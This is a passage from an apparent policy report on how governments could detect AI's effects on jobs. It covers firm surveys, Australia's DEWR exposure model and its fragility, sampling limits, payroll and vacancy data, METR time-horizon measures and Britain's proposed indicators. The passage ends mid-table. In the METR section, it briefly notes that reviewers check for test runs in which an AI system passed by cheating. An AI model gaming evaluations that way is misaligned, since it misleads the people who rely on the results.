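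An agency would have to match each firm's survey answers to its tax or payroll records to find out whether firms that adopted AI later changed their hiring or pay. Many European boards have no guaranteed right to this microdata. The ONS has built a dataset linking employers and employees that could support this work in Britain. Aldasoro and colleagues used company accounts and the EIB's survey instead of government records. A small board could copy this method only if it had money for a survey and a licence for the accounts.

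The cheapest way to improve the data is to add questions to an existing survey. The most useful questions would cover what share of staff use AI in their daily work, which tasks they use it for, and whether AI does those tasks alone. The Australian Bureau of Statistics already plans more AI questions for 2026–27, so the Productivity Commission could ask it to include these. ONS aims to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027.

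A new quarterly survey would cost more but would not need a huge sample. If 20% of firms use AI and 2,500 randomly chosen firms reply, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The agency could then detect a change of about 2.3 points between two rounds. If AI use rose at the EU's recent pace of 6.5 points a year, the agency would detect the increase within two quarters.

Four rounds a year would require 10,000 replies. At an assumed A$100 each to collect and process, they would cost A$1 million a year. A government could afford that, but it would take most of the A$1.4 million that Australia's Productivity Commission expects to have for suppliers in 2029–30.

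Such a survey could track a national trend but not trends in individual industries. With 200 replies from an industry, the agency could reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more. To warn a minister about call centres or accounting firms, it would have to survey many more firms in those industries or use records the government already collects.

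## Can labour statistics show that AI is displacing workers?

Labour statistics can show that employment has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI, but so far they cannot reliably show that AI is the reason. The most thorough attempt by a government is a framework published on 8 July 2026 by the Office of the Chief Economist in Australia's employment department, DEWR. The office found a small loss of employment in exposed occupations, but the loss disappears under several reasonable changes to the method.

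### How the exposure scores are made

DEWR ranks occupations with scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, which adapted a method from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. Jobs and Skills Australia took the tasks listed for each occupation in Australia's official classification and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to score from 0 to 1 how far AI could automate each task. In a separate prompt, it asked how far AI could improve the work without reducing the labour it takes, which it calls augmentation. An occupation's score is the simple average across its tasks.

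Managers of child care centres, for example, have eight listed tasks. GPT-4 gave an automation score of 0.2 to three of them, including looking after children, and 0.3 to another four, including recruiting staff and talking to parents. Keeping the centre's records and accounts scored 0.7. The average of the eight scores is 0.31.

This average gives every task equal weight. If a manager spent half the week on records, weighting the tasks by time would raise the score to about 0.48. Jobs and Skills Australia tried time weights and found little difference overall, but a simple average can still mislead for a single occupation. A surgeon could have a low score even if AI changed surgery itself, because surgery is only one task on the list.

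The automation scores in Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) are for comparing occupations, and a score of 0.7 does not mean that AI can do 70% of a job. The report classes scores of 0.7 and above as high, and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as medium. About 4% of the workforce is in high-scoring occupations, 17% in medium-scoring ones and 79% in occupations that score below 0.5. The 4% figure that Danielle Wood cited therefore depends on where the agency set the threshold for a high score. It excludes information officers, who answer enquiries, because they score 0.66.

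The scores also assume that every employer uses AI to its full potential, and the task lists date from 2013. As a check, Jobs and Skills Australia compared the scores with votes on a website that asks visitors whether robots will take each job. The correlation was only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older set of scores by the American researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans had a correlation of −0.125. However, the website votes are not a reliable standard for judging either set.

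### What DEWR tracks

The framework starts with indicators that do not depend on exposure scores. In February 2026 unemployment was 4.2%, against an average of 5.5% in the decade before COVID, and 64.0% of people aged 15 or over were in work. The labour market has weakened since then. Unemployment was 4.4% in May, according to employment minister Rishworth's *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*. By October it had reached 4.9%, and the share of people in work had fallen to 63.3%, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor market cracks, RBA done* (2026). These figures do not show whether AI contributed to the weakening, but DEWR's description of a strong labour market needs updating.

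DEWR pays particular attention to young people because AI systems learn from textbooks and articles, so they can more easily replace a new graduate's knowledge than an experienced worker's judgement. Firms also tend to reduce hiring before they dismiss anyone. In February, unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 was 5.4%, lower than at any time in the five years before COVID. The share of these graduates in jobs that normally require a degree had risen slightly since ChatGPT's release, from 51.1% to 52.2%. The one worrying sign was that young graduates had lost some of their advantage over young people without degrees.

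Another indicator measures how quickly the mix of occupations changes, much like the churn measure that New Zealand's commission used. It is the share of workers who would have to change occupation for this quarter's mix to match last quarter's. If AI were rapidly reducing employment in some occupations, this share should rise, but it fell from 5.9% in November 2022 to 5.5% in February 2026.

DEWR sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Since November 2022, employment has grown by 5.6% in the most exposed group, which employs 27% of Australian workers, and by 9.5% in the least exposed. If the most exposed group had grown as fast as the least exposed, it would have roughly 150,000 more jobs. That figure is not an estimate of displacement, because the group's share of employment was already falling before ChatGPT was released and has continued to fall at a similar pace.

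Unemployment shows a similar pattern. Before COVID, the unemployment rate for people whose last job was in a highly exposed occupation averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than for those from the least exposed occupations. By November 2025 the gap was 0.2 points, but it had started to close around the beginning of the pandemic and was already down to 1.2 points when ChatGPT came out.

### The model

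DEWR's statistical model, which tries to separate a new effect from an old trend, covers 355 occupations over 45 quarters, from February 2015 to February 2026, with a break at November 2022. In simplified notation:

expected employment = exp[occupation effect + quarter effect + (β_pre × S × t_pre) + (β_post × S × t_post) + (β_shift × S × post)]

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Occupation effect | Allows for some occupations being much larger than others |
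| Quarter effect | Removes anything that changed employment equally in all occupations, such as a general slowdown |
| S | The occupation's exposure score, rescaled so that the average is 0 and one standard deviation is 1 |
| β_pre × S × t_pre | Measures whether exposed occupations grew faster or slower than others before the break; t_pre counts the quarters |
| β_post × S × t_post | Measures the same thing after the break |
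| β_shift × S × post | Allows for a one-off jump at the break; "post" is 0 before it and 1 after it |

The exponential function, exp, converts the sum into a number of workers, so a small coefficient can be read as a percentage change. The key figure, β_post minus β_pre, measures how far growth in exposed occupations departed from its earlier path.

Before ChatGPT, an occupation's exposure to AI made almost no difference to its employment growth (β_pre = 0.00004). Afterwards, more exposed occupations grew more slowly (β_post = −0.00138). The difference is about −0.0014, so employment in an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure fell about 0.14% further below its earlier trend each quarter. Over 13 quarters that adds up to 1.8%, and the one-off shift adds another 0.1%, which gives DEWR's estimate of about 2%.

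For an occupation with 50,000 workers, a 2% loss is 1,000 jobs. DEWR's 95% confidence interval for the quarterly change implies a loss of between 0.3% and 3.4% over the whole period, or between 150 and 1,700 jobs. These losses are relative to the trend, so the occupation could have grown throughout.

DEWR also estimated the relationship separately for each quarter, using November 2022 as the baseline. Only one of the 31 estimates for earlier quarters was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Six of the 13 later estimates were significantly negative, mostly in recent quarters. That timing would fit firms gradually adopting better AI systems, but the estimates vary too much from quarter to quarter to show when the change began.

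### Where the result holds and where it fails

DEWR then tested more than a dozen variations of the model, and the table shows the most informative ones. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Change to the model | Estimate compared with the original | p-value |
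|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.018 |
| Start the data in 2010 | Slightly smaller | 0.019 |
| Ignore the first year after ChatGPT | Larger | 0.005 |
| Drop the COVID period | Smaller | 0.14 |
| Drop both | Similar | 0.042 |
| Use Felten and colleagues' exposure scores | Smaller | 0.25 |
| Use Anthropic's exposure scores | Near zero | 0.95 |
| Measure hours instead of jobs | Similar | 0.07 |
| Measure job advertisements instead of jobs | Opposite sign | 0.09 |
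| Give large occupations more weight | About 50% larger | 0.019 |
| Allow for each occupation's sensitivity to the business cycle | Similar | 0.017 |
| Use ordinary regression on logarithms | None | 0.996 |

The failures with other exposure scores are the most serious, although DEWR has good reasons to prefer the Australian scores. Felten and colleagues measured exposure to AI in general, whether it replaces or assists people, so psychologists rank near the top. Both alternative sets of scores also use American occupations, and DEWR could match only about three-quarters of Australian occupations to these.

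But Anthropic's scores draw on what people use Claude for, whereas the Australian ones come from GPT-4's estimates of what AI could do. If AI were already displacing many workers, the occupations where people use it most should show some sign of it. Using Anthropic's scores, DEWR found none. The results may differ because Claude's users are not typical, or because the Australian scores mainly pick out clerical jobs that were declining anyway.

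The COVID test is harder to interpret. Leaving out early 2020 to late 2022 removes a very unusual time for the labour market, but also the start of a lasting shift towards health and care work, which has little exposure to AI. If governments pay for more carers, low-exposure employment grows, and the difference can appear in the model as an effect of AI even if no clerk has lost a job.

Workers who move between occupations also distort the comparison. Suppose 1,000 clerks lose their jobs to AI and all become carers. Employment in exposed occupations falls by 1,000 and employment in other occupations rises by 1,000, so the gap widens by 2,000 although total employment has not changed. The model would detect a real shift away from clerical work, but not an overall loss of jobs.

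The job advertisements are also evidence against the result. If AI were discouraging employers from hiring, advertisements should fall before employment does. Instead, advertisements for exposed occupations were already growing more slowly than those for other occupations before ChatGPT's release, and the gap narrowed afterwards.

The original finding therefore seems too fragile for a minister to act on. But every change to the time period produced a negative estimate, and the estimate was larger when DEWR left out the first year, when few firms had adopted AI. A real but small effect could produce this pattern.

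### What the framework leaves out

DEWR did not measure pay. It expects any effect on wages to appear later than an effect on employment, because pay tends to adjust slowly.

The framework also contains no data on which firms use AI or plan to. If employment in exposed occupations did not fall, DEWR could not tell whether firms had yet to adopt AI or whether new work had offset the displacement. A government would need different policies in each case, because in the first, most of the effect could be yet to come.

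The model also could not detect an effect that was the same in all occupations, because its quarter effect would absorb it. DEWR relies on the general indicators, such as youth unemployment, to reveal such a change.

### The Reserve Bank's tool

Four months after DEWR's report, a Reserve Bank of Australia economist published a simpler tool in *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026). It groups occupations by the same Jobs and Skills Australia scores and compares their outcomes before and after November 2022. Its groups take account of the number of workers in each occupation, whereas DEWR's contain equal numbers of occupations. The tool also follows young workers and graduates, but it has no model for attributing changes to AI.

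The Reserve Bank has its own reason to be interested, because central banks try to estimate the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation. If AI raised that rate, cutting interest rates to bring unemployment down could push up prices instead.

Major found little evidence that AI had materially disrupted the labour market, but tentative signs of weaker outcomes in exposed occupations, especially for young workers. The analysis uses the same exposure scores as DEWR's, so it does not independently confirm DEWR's findings, and any errors in the scores would affect both. The Reserve Bank's regular conversations with businesses are an independent source, which Major recommends considering alongside the tool.

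### Why studies abroad disagree

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers, and reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, so a company shrinking for other reasons would not by itself explain the decline. The paper found no comparable effect on pay.

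Other studies have found similar results. DEWR's research review cites Klein Teeselink (2025), who found some negative effects in Britain, mostly on younger workers in exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who developed Anthropic's exposure scores, found small negative effects in the United States, but only for young workers.

But Gimbel, Kendall and Kulsakdinum (2026) at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption in the wider American labour market. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no significant fall in employment in occupations more exposed to AI.

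These findings can all be true. Suppose that young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of a country's workers. A 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.26%, and growth elsewhere could easily hide it. DEWR notes that the studies finding no overall effect generally cannot rule out losses for particular groups.

It is harder to establish whether AI caused the decline among young Americans. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work could explain it, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Firms whose staff work remotely may prefer experienced people, who need less training and supervision. Allowing for shocks to each firm would not rule out this explanation if a firm's programmers work at home while its receptionists come to the office.

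Researchers could try to separate the effects of AI and remote work by looking at AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. If hotels and clinics are also hiring fewer young receptionists, remote work is unlikely to be the reason. A decline confined to occupations with many remote workers would make AI a less convincing explanation.

Australian evidence on young workers is mixed. Gross argues in *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?* that Australia is a good test case because Australians use AI a lot but the country has had little of the American data-centre boom. According to DEWR, Gross's study of linked administrative records found that earnings and hiring in exposed occupations were no worse overall, but it found some signs of reduced hiring of young workers. A study by CSIRO researchers found no negative effects.

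Gupta (2026), in *The AI jobs debate has a twist*, describes an analysis of millions of advertisements by SEEK, an Australian job site. It found that openings for early-career workers had grown in occupations where AI mostly assists people and shrunk where AI mostly does the work, with the growth larger so far. If that is right, a single AI exposure score that mixes the two kinds of occupation could hide both effects.

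### How large a fall a survey can detect

DEWR's employment data come from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews a sample of households. If the survey reaches one worker in 400, roughly the Australian rate, an occupation with 40,000 workers would have about 100 people in the sample. The standard error of such a count is roughly its square root, so it would be about ten people, or 10%.

Comparing two separate samples increases the uncertainty, because both estimates contain errors. The standard error of the change is about 14%, and a fall has to be about twice as large to stand out from chance. The formula is:

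smallest detectable fall ≈ 2 × √2 ÷ √(number of people in the sample)

| Workers in the occupation | People in the sample | Standard error of one estimate | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 20% | 57% |
| 40,000 | 100 | 10% | 28% |
| 200,000 | 500 | 4.5% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 2% | 6% |

If a country had 10,000 translators, more than half could lose their jobs before a comparison of two surveys reliably showed a decline. This figure is approximate because it assumes a simple random sample, whereas real surveys interview several people in the same household and adjust the results to match the population. Averaging several quarters would reduce the error but delay the result.

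DEWR's model can detect much smaller changes because it combines all 355 occupations. Its published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points over the 13 quarters, so the model could detect a loss of about 1.6% per standard deviation of exposure. However, it can only show a pattern across occupations, so a minister could not use it to find out whether translators in particular are losing work.

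Sampling error also weakens the indicator of how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Suppose there were 355 occupations of equal size, with 100 people from each in each survey. Even if nobody changed occupation, chance differences between two independent surveys would suggest that about 5.6% of workers had moved, which is about the same as DEWR's actual figure.

In practice the number would be lower, because the Australian survey interviews many of the same people in consecutive quarters and some occupations are far larger than others. But much of the 5.5% is probably noise, so the indicator would barely respond if AI moved a further 0.5% of workers between occupations, though it could still detect a major shift.

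### When people stop answering

All these calculations assume that enough people reply. If half as many did, the standard errors would be 41% larger, and the smallest detectable fall in an occupation of 40,000 would rise from 28% to 40%. A statistics office can compensate by contacting more households, but that does not correct for any differences between people who reply and people who don't. Someone who has just lost a job may have moved house, or may not want to discuss it with an interviewer.

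Britain has had the most serious problems. In the early 2010s nearly half of the households that ONS approached for its Labour Force Survey took part, but by the summer of 2023 only about 17% did. That October ONS suspended its main estimates from the survey and temporarily estimated changes in employment from payroll tax and benefit records. It resumed publication in February 2024 after adjusting the method, and also increased the sample and brought back face-to-face interviews.

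A British counterpart to DEWR would have struggled to track employment by occupation during this period. Figures for single occupations lose the most reliability when a survey's sample shrinks, and a change in who answered could easily have been mistaken for a change in employment around the time that firms began adopting generative AI. In the United States, the response rate for the equivalent survey has fallen from about 90% to below 70% since the early 2010s. That is still high enough for national totals, but the decline makes small groups harder to track.

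### What payroll, tax and vacancy records add

Payroll records avoid most of these problems because they cover nearly every employee. Australian employers report each payment to the tax office through Single Touch Payroll. DEWR may use these data in future updates, which it has had to pause until late 2026 while the statistics bureau changes its survey. With full coverage, a 3% fall in an occupation of 40,000 would show up as 1,200 fewer people in the records, with no sampling error.

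Payroll records often lack a worker's occupation because the tax office does not need it to collect tax. An analyst may have to take it from an annual tax return or an older census, so a clerk who became a programmer in March could still be counted as a clerk in December. The records also miss most self-employed people. If a newspaper dismissed its illustrators and hired some of them back as freelancers, the payroll data would exaggerate the loss of work.

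Data from a private payroll company can include job titles, which allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to study young workers by occupation. But the company's customers may not be typical employers, and the set of customers changes over time.

Vacancy data provide an earlier signal, since a firm usually advertises a post weeks before anyone fills it. Online advertisements are easy to count and cover individual occupations, but the counts leave out jobs that firms fill through personal contacts, and one advertisement can stand for several posts. Job advertisements fell by at least 37% in all five of DEWR's exposure groups after November 2022. They fell mainly from the peak of a hiring boom, so most of the drop probably has little to do with AI.

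The Australian Bureau of Statistics recently began asking employers directly about AI in its quarterly vacancy survey, and *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026) reports the results. About 4% of businesses said AI had reduced their vacancies, less than 1% said it had increased them, and about 82% reported no effect. The share reporting a reduction was highest in information media and telecommunications, at 16%. Eight per cent of businesses expected AI to reduce their vacancies over the next 12 months.

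Unlike employment figures, these survey answers come from the people who decide whether to hire. But the results show how many businesses are affected, not how many jobs, so a bank that dropped 500 vacancies counts the same as a shop that dropped one. The survey also excludes businesses with fewer than five employees. Managers may not know why a post disappeared, especially if it was lost in a general budget cut that AI savings helped to justify.

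### Hiring that never happens

Firms can shrink an occupation considerably by not replacing people who leave, and unlike a layoff, this leaves no displaced worker in the records. About 15% of Australian workers change occupation in a year, according to Jobs and Skills Australia. Suppose an accounting occupation employs 50,000 people and loses 7,500 a year at that rate, and firms normally replace them all, 3,000 of them with graduates. If firms start using AI for routine bookkeeping and hire half as many graduates, the occupation will have 1,500 fewer jobs after a year, without any layoffs.

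Total employment in the occupation has fallen by 3%, but the survey described above could only detect a fall of about 25% or more. Looking at new graduates in the survey would not help either. Firms normally hire about 750 in a quarter, of whom only about two would be in the sample, compared with one after the cut in hiring.

In payroll records, the number of graduates hired would fall from 3,000 to 1,500, a 50% drop, even though the change in total employment would be too small to notice. An agency that wants to detect displacement early should therefore count new hires and pay less attention to the number of people in each occupation. Major's summary of the international evidence supports this, since the early signs abroad have been lower employment and fewer people finding jobs rather than more layoffs.

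DEWR's survey-based measure of hiring, the share of employees who started with their employer in the previous three months, fell from 5.5% in November 2022 to 4.2% in February 2026. But most of the decline came from people moving less often between jobs. People without work were still finding jobs at a higher rate than before the pandemic, and higher interest rates may explain much of the slowdown.

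The unemployment figures by exposure group would miss the graduates, because DEWR groups unemployed people by their last occupation and so leaves out anyone who has never had a job. A graduate who settles for a job in a café is counted as employed in a less exposed occupation. If many graduates did this, DEWR would see fewer of them in degree-level jobs, but it would not know which profession had stopped hiring.

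### What a productivity agency could run itself

Any agency with an economist could reproduce most of DEWR's framework. The employment data, vacancy data and exposure scores are all public. DEWR estimated the model with free software, and its 15,975 observations are few enough for an ordinary laptop to handle. European boards could start from the ILO's own scores, which use the international classification of occupations. They would need enough years of data for detailed occupations, which could be difficult in small countries, where surveys include few people in each occupation.

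An agency that repeated the calculation every quarter could improve on it by publishing results for several exposure scores side by side and deciding in advance what would count as a warning, such as a significant loss under at least two of the scores for three quarters in a row. Australia's Productivity Commission must already use two models, where practicable, when ministers ask for a report that relies on modelling.

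Counting new hires would require individual payroll or tax records. The Productivity Commission already uses de-identified tax, welfare and business records, so it could probably get access to them. The Dutch and Danish agencies already use records on individual firms. If their statistics offices linked their technology surveys to those records, the agencies could test whether firms hire fewer young people after adopting AI. This would be much better evidence of whether AI is the cause than a comparison of occupations.

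Boards that lack staff, such as those in Belgium, Ireland and France, could ask their statistics offices for a quarterly table of new hires by age and occupation, so that the boards would not have to handle confidential records. If the records lacked occupations, the table could use industries instead, but it would then not show whether a fall in graduate hiring at banks meant fewer tellers or fewer analysts.

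No productivity agency could run a large enough household survey or ask thousands of employers every quarter why they did not hire, and none could force people or employers to answer. An agency would depend on the statistics office for this data, as DEWR does, but it could suggest that the new Australian vacancy survey also ask employers how many posts they left unfilled because of AI.

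## Could a warning come early enough to inform policy?

A warning based on what AI can do could reach ministers before firms change their hiring, but it would not show which jobs are at risk. Employment data would allow a more specific warning, but probably only after job losses had begun. Governments are also slow to act on advice. In New Zealand, the government responded to an inquiry into technology and work 28 months after ministers requested it.

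### Measuring the length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known indicator of AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the system is likely to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

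METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which the system passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the system completes a 10-hour task 80% of the time and a 160-hour task 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure that METR also publishes, is therefore 10 hours.

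*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated that o3, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person that long. The paper also found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

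METR had to change its tasks to keep up with AI models. In May 2026 it began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The new estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors are plausible because METR often estimates human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. In its January 2026 revision, it had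 timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed how 26 AI systems performed on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A government can use the horizon to tell whether AI is improving quickly, but it should not treat each doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress.

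### Comparing AI with professionals

Another kind of indicator compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. OpenAI's GDPval test contains more than 1,300 tasks based on real work products, which took experts an average of seven hours each. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cited an October 2025 result in which the best system's work was at least as good as the expert's in nearly half of cases. That result is more than a year old, so the share is probably higher today.

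GDPval's tasks are closer to office work than METR's, because they cover the kinds of documents professionals produce. But each task is precisely specified and self-contained, whereas a lawyer or accountant often spends much of the week finding out what the client needs.

Hong (2026) used a simpler method at Epoch AI, a research group. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six AI systems real tasks from Epoch's work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A government department could run the same kind of test on its own letters or briefings, and its staff already know what good work looks like.

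The OECD's AI capability indicators, introduced in 2025, rate AI on five-level scales for human abilities such as language, social interaction and handling objects. They cover far more of what people do at work than METR's tasks do. But a system could improve a great deal without reaching the next level, so the scales are better for comparing kinds of work than for detecting changes from one quarter to the next.

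Governments also test AI systems themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the most advanced systems, and the government plans to use its work to track capabilities. But the institute's tests mainly concern safety and security, as Lord Clement-Jones pointed out in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Hansard, *AI*, 2026), and a system that is good at breaking into computer networks is not necessarily good at office work such as payroll.

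### Why a longer horizon does not mean fewer jobs

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Like new hires, the people it times don't know the project, so an experienced employee might finish the same task in far less than eight hours. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a computer program cannot score.

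Checking an AI system's work also takes time. Suppose the system completes an eight-hour task half the time, and an employee needs one hour to check each result and eight hours to redo each failure. The employee then spends an average of five hours per task, which saves the firm three. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours and the firm saves nothing.

In general, a firm saves time only if checking takes less time than the task length multiplied by the probability of success. Capability tests measure the probability but not the checking time, which could be short for a spreadsheet and long for legal advice. Firms could also save more time if they knew which tasks the AI would get right. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

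The gap between tests and ordinary work is large even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon on the companies' own tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

Naam's ratios are less certain than they look because he estimated the METR horizons from a general index of capability, which may not be the best method, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any system. But OpenAI also reported that its systems did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks. If Naam is right that the gap has been widening since June, progress on tests will exaggerate how quickly AI is becoming useful to employers.

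The November update by Kinniment and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked AI systems to design evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard, while every system fell clearly short of it a year earlier. A monitor that tracked only coding tests would miss this kind of improvement, which matters more for managers and researchers.

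As in the translation example, firms may also use the time AI saves to serve more customers, so a capability indicator is most useful for deciding where to look. If systems suddenly became much better at bookkeeping, an agency could start asking accounting firms about their hiring.

### Exposure scores that go out of date

DEWR acknowledges that its 2025 exposure scores would be misleading if progress in AI has since changed how occupations rank. That seems likely, because AI is improving much faster at work that a computer can check than at work that depends on judgement.

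Suppose data entry clerks have an AI exposure score of 0.7 and programmers 0.5, and AI then gets much better at programming but hardly better at clerical work. Programmers start to lose jobs while clerks do not. An analyst using the old scores would see the occupation rated more exposed doing better, and might conclude that AI was not displacing anyone.

DEWR already tracks some indicators that do not use the scores, and it plans to add alternative scores as they become available. It could also repeat the original scoring every year, since asking a newer system to rate the same tasks would be inexpensive.

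A new score might then differ from the old one because AI had improved or because the newer system judged the tasks differently. The agency could separate these effects by having people score a sample of tasks each time. It should also keep the old scores, because the 2025 scores may still be the best guide to what firms could automate in 2025.

### Britain's proposed indicators

The UK government published its assessment in January 2026 as part of the early work of its new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The assessment found that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or improve, compared with about 60% in the United States. AI is more likely to help than replace roughly half of these British workers, often because their jobs involve responsibility for other people or serious consequences if something goes wrong.

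The assessment also shows that employment figures can easily mislead. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. Programming is highly exposed to AI, but the government warned against blaming AI because industries with little exposure were also losing jobs. Hospitality accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

The government proposed six families of indicators for regular monitoring. It described its examples as illustrative and was still developing the exact measures. The last column of the table gives an estimate of when each family would change if AI began to displace workers.

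| Family | Examples | When it would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Length and complexity of tasks that AI completes alone; test scores | Before firms adopt the AI |
| Spread of AI | Adoption by size and type of firm; individual use | As firms adopt it |
| Changes in jobs | Exposure scores; job advertisements; tasks within occupations | As firms change their hiring |
| Effects on different groups | Regional differences; early-career compared with experienced workers | Soon after hiring changes |
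| The wider economy | Employment, productivity, wages, tax revenue | Last |
| New jobs | New occupations; skills that employers ask for | Uncertain |

This set is better for early warning than Australia's because it includes AI capability and adoption, which DEWR left out. If capability rose, then adoption, and job advertisements then fell in the same occupations, a government would have much stronger evidence of displacement than it would from a fall in employment alone.

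But the assessment's figure for AI progress may already have been out of date. The government wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, citing METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). That study had noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. Ministers who read only the government's summary could have underestimated how fast AI was improving.

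### Who could judge these measures

No national productivity agency appears to employ people who test AI systems, and many European boards have hardly any staff. The UK government has its own testers, but all the main capability figures in its assessment came from outside organisations, including companies that sell AI.

An agency does not need to run the tests itself. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and one blogger, ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis with AI writing nearly all the code. A good economist could do the same and could understand Fithian's statistical objections. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, in which case the doubling time might be wrong. An outsider would need more data from METR to check this.

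Deciding whether a test resembles real work is harder for an agency of economists. Someone who has worked in a call centre, for example, would notice that a test contains no angry customers. Jobs and Skills Australia has this kind of expertise, so a productivity agency could ask it to review the tests. The productivity agency could also borrow an engineer from an AI security institute to explain how companies train systems to do well on them.

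In a House of Lords debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the AI Security Institute, which tests AI, had the expertise and resources to assess risks such as job losses. Lord Leong replied for the government that its centre of expertise on jobs was the AI and the Future of Work Unit, and that the institute was "well placed" to work with the unit. He did not give staff numbers or describe the institute's expertise in labour economics.

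Outside testers also set their own priorities. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system, and it warns that its results are not a complete record because it skips some releases. An agency that wanted a figure every quarter might have to pay for one.

### From a change in hiring to a government response

A labour market warning reaches ministers after firms change their hiring, the statistics office collects and publishes data that include the change, and an agency analyses the data and reports. Ministers then decide what to do. The data's reference period, the time they describe, may have ended long before publication.

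New Zealand's inquiry shows how slow the last stages can be. Five ministers requested it in February 2019, and the Commission delivered its final report 13 months later, on 31 March 2020. The government presented the report to Parliament in May, according to the New Zealand Productivity Commission, and responded in June 2021, 15 months after the report was delivered.

In much of its response, the New Zealand Government postponed decisions further. The Commission had recommended student loans for people taking short courses, which would have helped displaced workers retrain. The Government promised to have officials assess the idea for future budgets. It also agreed that better income support for people who lose their jobs had merit, and a forum of government, business and unions was to produce a model for public consultation by the end of 2021.

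The pandemic explains some of this delay. The Commission had also found little sign of imminent disruption, so the government had no strong reason to hurry. But an ordinary inquiry with public consultation takes about a year even without a pandemic.

Australia's monitoring framework was much faster. DEWR used employment data for February 2026 in a report published in July. It also presented other figures as of February, even when newer ones were available, so that all the indicators covered the same month. Its unemployment figure was therefore out of date when the report came out. An agency trying to give an early warning should publish the newest figure for each indicator and state its date.

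DEWR planned to update the framework every quarter but could not until late 2026, because the statistics bureau was changing how it classifies occupations in its labour force survey. DEWR's model compares the same 355 occupations over time, and its exposure scores use the old classification. If the bureau splits one group of clerks into two, for example, an analyst has to work out which workers belong in each new group before comparing 2027 with 2025. Unemployment kept rising meanwhile, and nobody could run the model to see whether exposed occupations were most affected.

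The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow during each of these delays, using growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

| Delay | Months | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEWR: February data to July report | 5 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
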